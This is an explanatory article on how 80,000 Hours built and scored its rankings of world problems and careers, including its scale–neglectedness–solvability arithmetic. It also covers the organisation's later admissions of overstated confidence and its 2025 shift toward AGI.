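# How 80,000 Hours came to say it had overstated its career and problem rankings

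## What does 80,000 Hours rank, and how did it score the problems?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do good through their careers. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it, and it is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and take the most effective ways of doing good. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd traces its origin to data on health treatments that the philosopher Toby Ord had shown him. The best treatments prevented about 60 times as much ill health per dollar as the median treatment. The original analysis had mistakes that inflated the top result, but the best treatments stayed well ahead after correction. If treatments differed that much, whole problems might differ even more, and the choice of problem could matter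 more than anything else about a job.

That thought is the basis for the problem ranking, an ordered list of the world problems where 80,000 Hours thinks an additional person can do the most good. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) explains that the question is what to do given how the rest of society already spends its resources. A huge problem that already receives a great deal of money can therefore rank below a smaller one that almost nobody works on. The staff also rank "in expectation", which means that they count a small chance of a very large benefit in proportion to both the chance and the benefit.

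80,000 Hours separately ranks the career paths that it thinks have the highest expected impact. Its website director, who signs as Arden, told a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, that the staff rank a path lower, or leave it out, if most people could not follow it. Examples include becoming a public intellectual and, as an extreme case, becoming president of the United States. Arden agreed that trying for the presidency might be worthwhile, but thought that the site should give its space to careers that at least "a healthy handful of readers" could reach. A career may therefore rank low only because few people can take it up, whereas a problem's rank is a judgement about the value of extra work on it.

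The tone of these lists matters because 80,000 Hours helped bring many people into effective altruism. If its advice sounded firmer than it should have, many people chose their work while hearing it that way. *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, recruited more than 3,500 people and asked which factors had been important in getting them involved in the movement. 80,000 Hours came first, at 58.0%, ahead of personal contact with other members (44.0%) and effective altruism groups (36.8%). Respondents could choose several answers and chose 3.7 on average, so the figure does not mean that 80,000 Hours alone brought in more than half of them, and 13.5% had first heard of effective altruism there. The survey also leaves out people who read the advice but never joined.

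### From ratings to arithmetic

An early list, 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014), rated eleven causes from 1 to 5 on importance, tractability and "uncrowdedness". Prioritisation research and promoting effective altruism tied for first, each scoring 5, 4 and 5. 80,000 Hours or its parent charity worked in both areas, which 80,000 Hours itself noted as a possible source of bias. Global catastrophic risks, which included dangers from future technologies such as AI, came third with 4, 2 and 5.

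The staff described the entries as informed guesses and warned readers, "Do not read too much into the order of the list". The list was also not ordered by total rating. Research policy, with 9.5 points, ranked above factory farming and global health, which had 10 each. A 4 was better than a 3, but the numbers did not correspond to any scale, so nobody could say how much better.

With the scores of 2016 and 2017 the organisation tried to put a size on the differences. It announced a rewritten method in February 2017, in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, and set out the details in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. What the staff wanted to know was how much good one more unit of resources (a dollar, say, or a year of someone's work) would do on a given problem. That is very hard to estimate directly, so they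 split it into three factors:

- Scale: how much better would the world be if the whole problem were gone?
- Solvability: what fraction of the problem would go away if the effort on it doubled?
- Neglectedness: how little effort does the problem get now?

Neglectedness matters because one more person is a large proportional increase in a field of ten and a tiny one in a field of ten thousand. Written as fractions, the three factors multiply like this:

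good done ÷ extra unit = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra unit)

The share solved and the proportional increase each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving the good done per extra unit.

Suppose, for example, that the world loses a million years of healthy life to a problem every year, 100 people work on it, and doubling their number would solve 1% of it. The second hundred people would save 10,000 healthy years annually, or 100 each. If 1,000 people already worked on the problem, doubling their number would take another 1,000, who would save the same 10,000 years between them, or only 10 each.

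Real problems differ far more than this. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, so factory farming is over 1,000 times more neglected. To keep the numbers manageable, the staff used logarithmic ratings, on which every two points stand for a factor of ten. Because log(ABC) = log A + log B + log C, they could add the three ratings to get a problem score instead of multiplying the underlying quantities. If two problems' scores differ by *d* points, an extra person does 10^(*d*/2) times as much good on the higher-scoring one, which is 10 times for two points, about 32 times for three and 100 times for four.

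These are some of the ratings that 80,000 Hours used:

| Rating | Scale: cut in extinction risk | Scale: healthy years saved each year | Neglectedness: direct annual spending | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | $100,000 or less | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | $10 million | 100% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
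| 0 | 0.0000001% | 100 | $100 billion | 0.01% |

The invented problem gets 8 for scale, 4 for solvability and 8 for neglectedness (a staff of 100 counts the same as $10 million in spending), for a total of 20. 80,000 Hours also published a conversion from problem scores back into impact, in which a score of 20 means one extra person saves 100 healthy years of life a year, the same answer as before. It advised against relying heavily on such absolute figures and preferred to use the scores to compare problems.

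Readers could then add up to 4 points for personal fit, meaning how likely they were to do well in the area. Someone who might become a world leader in the field got 4, and someone with no motivation or relevant skills got 0. Four points represented a factor of 100, so fit alone could reverse the order of two problems with very different scores.

### How much weight could the scores bear?

Suppose one problem scores 27 and another 23. The 4-point gap means that extra work on the first does 100 times as much good. But if the first score is 2 points too high and the second 2 points too low, both problems should score 25, and extra work on either does the same amount of good.

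80,000 Hours thought errors of about this size were quite possible. Beside its example scores from 2017, it warned that some "could easily be wrong by a couple of points" and that the scores might be "too spread out". *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this warning and argues that, taken literally, it could put factory farming level with AI.

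In the framework article, the staff wrote that a difference of 4 or more gave them "a reasonable level of confidence" that one problem was the more effective to work on. They treated 3 or less as more of a close call. This can be consistent with errors of a couple of points. If each problem score has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 2 points, and the errors are independent and bell-shaped, the gap between two scores has a typical error of about 2.8. A measured gap of 4 would then favor the wrong problem roughly 8% of the time. But the warning may have been about the separate ratings for scale, neglectedness and solvability. If each of those three ratings is off by 2, the problem score is off by about 3.5, and a gap of 4 favors the wrong problem about 20% of the time. Both percentages rest on assumed errors, not measured ones. "A couple of points" fits either reading, though an 8%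 chance of being wrong and a 20% chance are rather different grounds for choosing a career.

Some problems scored 8 points higher than others, which implied that working on them was 10,000 times more effective, but the staff wrote that they did not believe the real differences were that large. A very high score might contain a mistake that nobody had noticed. The future is also so unpredictable that work on an apparently minor problem could turn out to be useful, which limits how far ahead any problem can be. The staff gave no corrected figure, so readers could not tell whether to replace 10,000 with 1,000 or with 10.

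The way a problem is defined can distort its ranking even when the estimates are accurate. Narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones. Fighting malaria, for instance, is one of the most promising parts of global health, so it scores higher by itself than the whole field does. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that a motivated person could move a problem up or down by defining it differently.

The method also has a mathematical flaw, which *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* examines. People care about the product of the three factors, and adding logarithmic ratings can misjudge that product when the factors are uncertain. Suppose doubling the effort on a problem has a 50% chance of solving all of it and a 50% chance of solving 0.01%. The ratings for these outcomes are 8 and 0. Their average is 4, which stands for 1%, but the expected share solved is about 50%. The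 80,000 Hours instructions avoid this error by having raters score a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as a certain 10% reduction. They don't address factors that rise and fall together, which can also bias the result, by an amount that has no general limit according to the same post.

### Why AI came out so far ahead

In 2016 risks from AI took first place. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site for the movement, summarised the scores of that year: among the ten areas, 80,000 Hours had found AI over a thousand times more promising than developing-world health, which came last. That is a gap of more than six points. (The Borgen Project's *Top Problems in the World That Can Be Solved* counts 11 problems on the list, again with AI first.)

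Random errors of a couple of points would seldom overturn a lead of that size. A different value judgement could, because it shifts the scores of a whole group of problems at once. The most important judgement was about future generations. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view, which treats effects on future generations as a key moral priority, and its staff wrote that for them, assessing scale meant asking which issues mattered most for those generations.

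80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* supposes one generation per century for the next 100 million years, or a million generations. It then compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if everyone who would have lived later counts too. On the latter view, a problem that might end civilisation outranks almost any problem that cannot.

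This judgement could affect the scores a great deal because the ratings covered wide ranges. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* notes that the 80,000 Hours ratings span eight orders of magnitude for scale, six for neglectedness and four for solvability. The staff also had to decide how to weigh extinction risk against health. On their table, cutting extinction risk by 0.1% equals saving 100 million years of healthy life every year. They called such trade-offs "extremely uncertain" and admitted that they had not fully explained their reasoning. Concern for future people also affected their view of neglectedness, since they argued that society badly undervalues future generations and so leaves unusually good opportunities for anyone who does value them.

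Readers could not easily see this from the short verbal summaries on the site. A forum user called OmariZi compared the entries for AI, nuclear security and factory farming, which ranked lowest of the three. AI had a "very large" impact, was "somewhat neglected" and was "moderately tractable". Factory farming had a "large" impact and was moderately neglected and moderately tractable. OmariZi asked why AI ranked so much higher. Ben, replying for the organisation, said that the ranking was partly an overall judgement call and then pointed to the numbers. 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at about 10%. It estimated that ending factory farming would raise the expected value of the future by between 0.01% and 0.1%. Ben concluded that the scale of AI was 100 to 1,000 times larger, so the difference between "very large"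 and "large" was four to six points.

The figure for factory farming is also about the future rather than the number of animals suffering now. Someone who cares a great deal about those animals and less about the distant future would have no reason to accept the ratio, even if the estimates behind it were good.

80,000 Hours knew that its ranking depended on such choices. In 2014 it had written out how the list might look for a reader who gave future generations less weight. The top five became promoting effective altruism, factory farming, global health, prioritisation research and immigration reform, and global catastrophic risks dropped out. The 2016 scores came with a quiz that let people change the assumptions.

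### Ranking without scores

80,000 Hours later dropped the numerical scores, which it had come to regard as misleadingly precise, but kept the three factors. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, part of the current career guide, still advises readers to look for problems that are big, neglected and solvable, by asking questions rather than adding up points.

The procedure that replaced the arithmetic is much less formal, according to Arden's account on the forum. Staff and outside advisers answer surveys about their personal rankings, and the staff discuss the results at length. One "point person", at that time Arden, then decides, without a vote or formula, how to combine it all into a list that the organisation can stand behind. Arden acknowledged that this gave one person's views "an outsized influence". The surveys are not public. The site names six representative advisers,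 and when a forum user observed that all of them were close to effective altruism and longtermism, Arden replied that there were many others it does not list.

The point person starts from the previous list and changes it when there is reason to. This is sensible for an organisation that had two research staff when Arden wrote and could not reopen every question each year. It also means that the old scores still have some influence, because the order they once supported stays in place until someone finds grounds to change it. 80,000 Hours has kept AI and catastrophic pandemics among its top issues since 2016.

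The order changes, often without a new study of the problem being moved. Arden said that changes more commonly follow from the surveys, feedback or world events. The staff added AI-enabled power grabs near the top in June 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). In 2024, 80,000 Hours had moved factory farming up among the top problems. Because the list no longer included scores, readers could not tell how far the staff thought the old gap of 100 to 1,000 times had narrowed.

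## What has 80,000 Hours said it overstated?

80,000 Hours has a public page of its errors, *Our mistakes*, which goes back to 2012. The organisation does not say in any entry that its staff presented the problem ranking or the career path ranking too confidently. Several entries come close, but each is about a particular piece of advice. The plainest admission about the problem scores is in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The lack of an entry is only weak evidence that the staff saw nothing to regret. 80,000 Hours described the page in April 2026 as a selection of lessons that was "not exhaustive", and by August it had put up a notice that it no longer maintained the page and had last updated it in early 2023.

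An adviser can overstate things in different ways. A claim may be too strong for its evidence, which leaves readers with a wrong idea of the world. Readers may think that the adviser holds a view more strongly than is the case, and then they are wrong about the adviser but may still have chosen a good career. Or the adviser may give a number that is more exact than anybody could know. 80,000 Hours has admitted to all of these, roughly as follows:

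| Year | Subject of the admission | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Earning to give | Readers took the view to be stronger than it was |
| 2015 | Replaceability | Claim too strong for its evidence |
| 2017 | Consulting and tech entrepreneurship | Published ranking went further than the staff's own view |
| 2018 | Survey on the value of new employees | Claim too strong for its evidence |
| 2018 | Who should go into AI safety research | Claim too strong for its evidence |
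| 2020 | Focus on AI | Readers took the view to be stronger than it was |
| 2023 | Problem scores | False precision |

### Earning to give and replaceability

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. In August 2014 the staff went to an effective altruism conference in San Francisco and found that many people there, who supposedly knew them best, saw them mainly as advocates of earning to give. The staff thought only a minority should do it, and that being associated with it had put off people who would otherwise have been interested in their advice.

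MacAskill published a correction on the 80,000 Hours blog in July 2015. In what he called a straw poll, he had asked four members of the team, including himself, what share of altruistic graduates from good universities should aim to earn to give in the long term, if they were open to any career. The answers were 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%, which were far from the public impression of the team's view.

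He blamed the impression partly on journalists, who liked a simple, controversial idea, and partly on 80,000 Hours, which had led with earning to give "as a marketing strategy" when it launched. He later said that the staff had often used earning to give to illustrate their advice and had not pushed back when reporters wanted to focus on it. He regretted this but denied that anyone had set out to mislead.

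On the mistakes page, the staff wrote that they had always thought a minority should earn to give, while MacAskill wrote that they used to think "at least a large proportion" should. Both can be true, since 40% is a large proportion and also a minority. But MacAskill's statement means that some readers were remembering older advice rather than misreading the current advice.

The correction seems to have gone too far as well. 80,000 Hours later said that a post about earning to give had created "a much stronger meme than we intended". By 2019, some readers had concluded that it considered earning to give a bad option for almost everyone, according to Arden Koehler's *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job-search frustration* (2019). 80,000 Hours still considered it the best option for a substantial number of people. Koehler, who later became the website director, wrote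 the 2019 post in a personal capacity before joining the staff full-time.

Replaceability was a more serious problem, because the advice itself was too simple. The idea is that if you turn down a job, someone else will probably do it, so you do less good in the job than you appear to. Todd's 80,000 Hours article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, another surgeon would probably have performed some of them, so her true impact is less than 100 lives, but the argument does not show how much less. If her replacement would have saved 50 of those people, her impact is still 50 lives.

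Todd gave several reasons why people are often less replaceable than the argument suggests. An employer may not find anybody else at the same salary. The best candidate may be much better than the second best. And the person who would otherwise have taken the job can do good elsewhere.

Todd admitted that in its early days 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that people's direct impact in a job was typically near zero. It had also used this argument as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs, because somebody else would do the harm anyway. He called this "a misleadingly simple view" and apologised for it. He also mentioned that he had written in his master's thesis in 2012, the year 80,000 Hours began, that the importance of replaceability was highly uncertain. So the staff had doubts from the start, but left them out because they found the full argument hard to explain. They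 then took too long to correct people who were misusing the short version.

Todd worried that some people had turned down jobs at high-impact organisations as a result, possibly including jobs at 80,000 Hours. Like the error about earning to give, this one made donating seem more valuable compared with direct work. If others would do your job just as well, you have little effect by doing it, and what you do with your salary matters more because hardly anyone else would have donated the money.

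In the same review on the mistakes page, the staff said they had come to think that personal fit mattered more than they had originally believed. They had also written about it so rarely that readers may have thought they valued it even less than they did. A ranked list becomes less useful to a particular person the more fit matters. In 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), the staff still found that people gave too much weight to the concrete options on the site, and too little to their own fit or to options they might come up with themselves.

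### A ranking that the staff did not agree with

The 2017 review also contains the closest thing on the mistakes page to an admission of error about a ranking. The career guide encouraged readers to build career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that help a person have more impact later. Some engaged readers concluded that they should start out in consulting, software engineering or tech entrepreneurship. The staff thought these were rarely the best early options for people who wanted to work on the top problems, and that most such people should go straight into one of the recommended paths or perhaps to graduate school.

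80,000 Hours attributed the confusion to its emphasis on flexible career capital, which is useful in many fields, over the specialised skills that the top problems need. But it had also listed consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of a career ranking. It had changed that page by the time of the review, although both options still ranked highly in the site's career quiz.

The staff titled this entry "People misunderstand our views on career capital", which is a little generous to themselves, because the list itself differed from what they thought. A reader who concluded that 80,000 Hours favoured consulting because it was at the top of the list had understood the list correctly.

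Some of the difference came from the intended audience. MacAskill's 2015 post recommended consulting to graduates who had no idea what they wanted to do long term, because it keeps many paths open. The 2017 review still says that consulting might be best for someone who is very uncertain. The answer is different for a reader who has already settled on, say, AI policy, and a single ranked list can't give both answers.

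A year later, the old article on career capital still misrepresented the staff's views. In their 2018 review, they agreed with forum users who had criticised this, and said they should have put a warning on the article a year earlier. They had hundreds of pages of old content and the equivalent of two full-time people working on content, one of whom was mostly busy with the podcast. Advice could therefore stay on the site, just as firmly worded, long after its writers had changed their minds.

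The original 2017 review has two further items that the staff left off the mistakes page, both with headings that begin "Maybe". One concerns the suggestion, made by some people, that 80,000 Hours relied too much on "clickbaity" titles, funny images and a more opinionated style, at the expense of its credibility. The staff were unsure how much this mattered, and noted that such headlines often more than doubled traffic from Facebook in tests, but they decided to aim for more balance and nuance. They therefore knew that firm-sounding content brought in more readers, though they did not say here that the rankings were overconfident.

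### The talent survey and the bar for AI research

In 2017, about 30 leaders in effective altruism answered a survey that asked, among other things, how much new employees were worth to their organisations. They said their organisations would have paid $3.6 million for three extra years of a senior employee's time, or $1.2 million a year, and $1.2 million for three extra years of a junior employee's time, or $400,000 a year. In 2016, the average answer for one extra year of the most recent hire's time was $130,000. The questions were not identical, but the yearly figures were about three to nine times as high in 2017, which is a reason to wonder how well anyone could judge these values.

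80,000 Hours nevertheless used the new figures to estimate that a year of its own employees' time would have been worth $528,000 elsewhere, up from $86,000 for the year before, and to put dollar values on the career changes it had brought about. The figures also supported its view that effective altruism had a greater shortage of people than of money, and that working directly on a problem therefore usually did more good than earning to give.

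The staff repeated the survey the next year. *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), a summary on the forum, reports that organisations would usually give up over a million dollars in donations to get the right senior person three years earlier. 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) notes that the results had changed little, which gave the staff "more confidence" in the 2017 ones. Similar answers in two years are good evidence that leaders held these views, but much weaker evidence that the views were right, because leaders could have overlooked the same things both times.

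In their 2018 review, the staff said too little thought had been given to the time senior people spend hiring and managing new recruits, which can cancel out much of what the recruits add. 80,000 Hours concluded that it should have been more sceptical about the results, especially those on the value of recent hires, and that neither it nor anyone else should rely on the figures so heavily. It did not think its core advice needed to change.

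The phrase "talent gaps" also confused some readers. The staff meant that organisations lacked people with specific skills. These readers thought it meant that any generally capable person could easily get a job at an effective altruism organisation, and learned that this was wrong when they applied.

Koehler thought the site's coverage made this worse. The staff knew the movement's own organisations best, so they were more likely to feature jobs there, even when less familiar employers offered jobs that could do more good. A path might be missing from the recommendations because it was worse than those on the site, or because the staff had not looked into it yet. Koehler advised readers to treat the recommendations as "tentative" and to stop thinking of careers as one big list from best to worst. How much good a career does depends on what other people do, and most of the careers on such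 a list would not be open to any given reader.

The 2018 review also covers advice that changed while people were already following it. Early that year, staff spoke to some key people in AI safety, who thought that anyone going into research should be able to get into one of the top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours eventually wrote "top 10" in its career review and said it was still unsure what to recommend. A student whose best option was the eighth-ranked programme would meet the "top 10" standard but not the stricter one.

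In 2017, 80,000 Hours staff advised people about technical AI research before they had properly looked into how high the bar for recommending it should be. By the time they knew more, some of those people were in graduate school or about to start, and the staff were not sure enough of the new standard to tell them to switch. A machine learning degree is also good preparation for AI policy, engineering and earning to give, though. In its notes to the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours reported that it had raised the bar for recommending technical AI research and that fewer people had moved into the field as a result.

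In 2019, 80,000 Hours also admitted to overstating its impact, by a factor of two according to one outside estimate. The admission concerned how many careers it had changed, not whether its advice was sound.

### How strongly did it favour AI?

The admission most relevant to the top of the problem ranking is in the 2020 review. The staff wrote that from about 2017 to 2019 they had given their most engaged readers the impression that 80,000 Hours cared about AI "to the exclusion of other priorities". As an example, they quoted a November 2019 forum post that described 80,000 Hours as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". This time they took the blame in the entry's heading, which says they caused readers to believe this.

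In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, an 80,000 Hours staff member who was later interim chief executive, also tried to measure the misunderstanding by informally polling several highly engaged members of the effective altruism community. He asked how important they thought 80,000 Hours considered AI compared with other longtermist priorities, then asked the staff what they actually thought.

The community members thought the staff valued AI careers 2 to 5 times more highly, relative to other longtermist priorities, than the staff actually did. They also overestimated the share of the movement's labour that the staff wanted to go to AI, by about a factor of two.

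An error of this size could easily change someone's choice of career. Suppose the staff thought an AI career was worth twice as much as an equally productive career in preventing pandemics. A biologist who would be three times as productive in pandemic work should choose that, because her work there would be worth 1.5 times as much. But if she trusted the staff and believed they put the ratio between 4 and 10, she would choose AI.

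On the old problem scores, however, a factor of 2 to 5 is only about 0.6 to 1.4 points, and the staff had warned that their scores could be off by more than that. The comparison is loose because Mayer asked about careers rather than whole problems.

The poll is limited evidence because it covered only "several" people, and highly engaged members of the community are not typical readers. It also can't show where the impression came from. Many other people in effective altruism were talking about AI in those years, and some respondents may have assumed that 80,000 Hours agreed with them. The comparison was only with other longtermist priorities, so the poll doesn't show whether readers misjudged how the staff ranked AI against factory farming or global health, where the published gaps were much larger.

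Mayer compared what readers thought the staff believed with what the staff did believe, but he compared neither with the evidence about AI. The poll therefore could not show whether the staff overrated or underrated the danger from AI. If they underrated it, the readers who misunderstood them might have been closer to the truth. The staff added that their views lined up reasonably well with the average response at a 2019 meeting of effective altruism leaders. This suggests their views were not unusual among the movement's leaders, though those leaders could all have been wrong.

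The entry is therefore an apology for how the staff came across. They still wrote in it that AI safety "remains our top priority problem", and by July 2022 they thought their recent content was more likely to understate the problem's importance than to exaggerate it.

### Whose views, and how precise?

Mayer could compare readers' guesses with the staff's views only because he asked the staff, which ordinary readers could not do. An entry from the 2021–2022 review suggests that the organisation itself was not always clear about what it thought. Its members disagreed more as the team grew, but the web team put off deciding what counted as an 80,000 Hours "house view" rather than the writer's own opinion, and how to tell readers which was which. The website director took this on as a project for 2023.

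A ranking under 80,000 Hours' name looks like something the whole staff agrees on, but readers could not tell whether it was that, a compromise or mostly one person's opinion. Leaving this unclear does not make any particular claim too strong.

The admission about the scores came at the end of 2023. On 20 December, a forum user, Vasco Grilo, asked 80,000 Hours how its staff arrived at the rankings, in a post titled *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank problems and careers?* (Grilo, 2023). Arden Koehler almost certainly replied that month, because she had been shown the question in advance so that she could answer quickly.

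She said the staff had dropped the scores because they did not think the rough calculations behind them "were actually driving our views", and because the results gave "a misleading sense of precision". She added that ranking problems and careers was messy, and that the staff could not be precise about it.

Careful readers already knew from the published warnings not to take the scores literally, so the remark about precision is the less surprising of the two. It is more troubling that the staff's views did not come from the calculations. A reader in 2017 could look up the ratings for AI, disagree with one of them, redo the sum and see the order change. That exercise was useful only if the staff had based their view of AI on the same calculation and would have changed their minds if the result changed.

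Koehler rejected the numbers but still supported the reasoning behind them. Later in the same discussion, she wrote that the framework of scale, neglectedness and solvability "substantially drives our views". She had planned to start full-time only in September 2019, well after the scores of 2016 and 2017, so her account is better evidence of how the team later viewed the numbers than of how it first arrived at the ranking.

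Grilo suggested building a new scoring model from the factors that actually drove the staff's views, so that the numbers would reflect those views accurately. Arden was unsure whether this would be worth a two-person research team's time. She also guessed that the new model, like the old one, would look more precise than it was.

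## How does it now tell readers how uncertain the rankings are?

In *Advice on how to read our advice*, Todd (2019) asked people who were new to the site to let it change their minds only in proportion to the chance that it was right. He thought the staff could hardly ever be more than about 70% confident in their answers, because choosing a career to do good is complex and few people have studied it. If they judge their own confidence well, about three in ten of even their firmest answers are wrong. Todd did not say which answers came near 70%, so readers could not tell whether the figure applied to the choice of AI as the top problem or only to narrower questions about careers.

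He also wrote that 80,000 Hours could not rank the best careers in a way that held for everyone. Even where the staff rated one path above another, he thought many people who could succeed in the higher-rated path should choose the other, because they would be better at it or because a particular job offered more room to advance. He wanted readers to take ideas from the lists and then make their own shortlist.

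The staff met a magician who had a realistic chance of getting a national television show but was considering consulting, partly because of articles on the site. They thought magic would build this person's career capital better, though they had no plans to add it to their recommended careers. Moving consulting down the 2017 career ranking would not have helped the magician much, because the best option was not on any list.

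Todd asked readers to trust older articles less and, when two articles disagreed, to believe the newer one. The staff aimed to put warnings on articles that no longer reflected their views, but he admitted that they hadn't always done so, as with the old article on career capital. Staff can only add a warning once they notice that an article is out of date, so readers also needed the general rule of trusting newer articles more.

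### Correcting the impression about AI

The 2020 poll found that engaged readers overestimated how strongly 80,000 Hours staff favoured AI over other longtermist priorities. 80,000 Hours said its new, broader lists of problems and careers were the most important remedy. When it posted the list of problems on the Effective Altruism Forum, it said it was "pretty uncertain" which problems were best to work on, even for someone who could do equally well at any of them.

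The staff had compiled the lists from six advisers' suggestions and their own ideas and research. One group of problems might be as pressing as the existing priorities, but nobody had investigated them enough to know. It included war between great powers, the governance of outer space and "stable totalitarianism", meaning a dictatorship that lasts with the help of new technology. A lower group included economic growth and migration restrictions. The staff thought some problems on the lists were probably as pressing as their top priorities, but they could not tell which. Many of their advisers guessed that 5–20% of the movement's resources should go to issues it had mostly ignored, and the staff believed the share actually going to those issues was well below that.

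This helps a reader more than a general disclaimer. A student of international relations, for instance, now had a specific reason to consider working on great power conflict instead of retraining for AI. The staff's later rankings also supported some of the guesses. Great power conflict is now one of the main problems on the list, and 80,000 Hours replaced stable totalitarianism in 2025 with AI-enabled power grabs, which covers similar ground and ranks near the top.

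The staff had looked mainly for ways to improve the long-term future, so the new list addressed the poll's comparison between AI and other longtermist work. It did little to show readers how confident the staff were in ranking AI above global health.

*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours published in July, also aired doubts about the movement's focus on AI. According to the episode description, Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered work on AI among the very best ways to improve the long-term future. But he thought the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny, given how much money and how many careers people had committed because of them. So someone can agree that AI belongs at the top of the list and still doubt the usual reasons for putting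 it there.

Garfinkel mentioned in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he had recorded the interview about a year before its release, which puts the recording in 2019, so it was not a response to the poll. The staff had also noted that they were already considering several of the remedies when they investigated the problem.

80,000 Hours decided against the most direct remedy, a post announcing that most people in effective altruism should not work on AI, because it feared another overcorrection like the one over earning to give. *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn* (Wildeford, 2015) shows how quickly the earlier message spread. By the middle of the month after MacAskill published his straw poll, Wildeford was treating its median answer, 15%, as the organisation's position and arguing for something closer to 50%, if not 80%.

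In *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, Koehler had described the difficulty of correcting readers who start from different beliefs. If one reader believes that 60% of people should earn to give and another believes that 5% should, a post saying the right share is lower than they think will help the first and mislead the second, and 80,000 Hours can't choose which of them reads it. The site's closest followers also see a correction most often, though they may need it least.

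The staff thought an overreaction would be especially harmful to AI safety, which they still ranked as the top problem. But their gentler approach left readers to work out the correction for themselves. A reader who saw a longer list of problems might conclude that 80,000 Hours had found more good options, without realising that it had never favoured AI as strongly as the reader had thought.

In a July 2022 note, the staff wrote that recent content was more likely to underplay AI than to exaggerate it. They cited no new poll, so this was their own impression of how they came across.

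### The bet on AGI

The next big change moved the site further towards AI. On 20 March 2025, Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* calls this the "April 2025 decision", though the announcement came in March.

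*We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains why 80,000 Hours chose this focus. They thought it plausible, though "far from guaranteed", that companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought people had a better chance of influencing the technology before laws and norms were in place. They wrote that they were "taking a bet" that might not pay off, and that they still did not think everyone should work on AI. They planned to decide what evidence would show that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the likely course of AI, but set a fairly high threshold for changing it.

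A staff member gave a further reason in the Forum discussion. 80,000 Hours had been struggling with how its website did not fully reflect the urgency staff felt about AI, and it wanted to communicate its views honestly. In 2020 it had found the opposite problem, overstatement. Understating a view can mislead readers as much as overstating it, so an adviser who is nearly convinced should not hide that to seem balanced.

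However, the new strategy makes parts of the ranking harder to correct. The staff expected to do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and to publish no new articles on them for the foreseeable future. 80,000 Hours now warns that its views on other problems rest mainly on past research and are unlikely to stay current. The staff will probably notice if AI progress stalls, but they are less likely to notice if someone finds a much better way to help farmed animals, which could change the order just as much.

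In June 2025, 80,000 Hours revised its problem list to fit the strategy. It replaced several separate categories with a more unified ranking, from its top priorities down to problems it considered less pressing, and folded nuclear weapons into great power conflict. It also removed "meta" problems, such as global priorities research, which aim to improve people's ability to solve other problems. The staff therefore no longer had to rank meta problems against the problems they were meant to help with, which they had always found difficult.

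The staff called their AI focus "a significant bet" that could prove wrong if AI development plateaued, the risks were lower than they thought, or other problems turned out to be more pressing. They expected to change their minds, "possibly quite a lot". They were also unsure about the order of the top problems, and thought power grabs might deserve more attention than AI takeover because so few people worked on them.

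These warnings are clearer than the ones most readers had in 2016, but a single list looks more exact than a set of categories. If one problem is fifth and another sixth, a reader may reasonably think that the staff have compared them and found a difference, whereas a reader who saw both in a group called "second-highest priorities" would learn only that they are roughly comparable.

### What does the current list tell readers?

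In the March 2026 version, 80,000 Hours calls the list its "best guess". It says it is "far from confident" in the exact order and fairly sure the order is wrong in at least some ways. It answers "Definitely not" to the question of whether it is sure about its rankings, because it has done only a modest amount of research on an enormous question.

The staff then identify four views that probably do most to determine the list. They expect AGI to transform the world, perhaps soon. They give great weight to catastrophes because of their scale. They think that all future generations matter. And they are willing to work on problems where nobody knows whether the work will help, as long as the expected benefit is high. They describe what happens without some of these views:

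| What a reader believes | How the ranking changes, according to 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|
| None of the four views | AI stands out less, while factory farming and global health move up |
| None of the four views, and animals do not matter morally | Global health might come first |
| Future generations and animals do not count, but AGI will be transformative and arrive as soon as 2030 | AI and pandemics plausibly stay at the top |

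The last row is an important change from the older argument for AI, which relied heavily on people who would live in the distant future. A reader who cares only about people alive today may now rank the same problems highest, because a catastrophe in the next few years would kill many of those people. For that reader, the crucial question is when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. That question is still very hard to answer, but events may settle part of it by 2030, which they wouldn't do for a disagreement about the moral importance of future generations.

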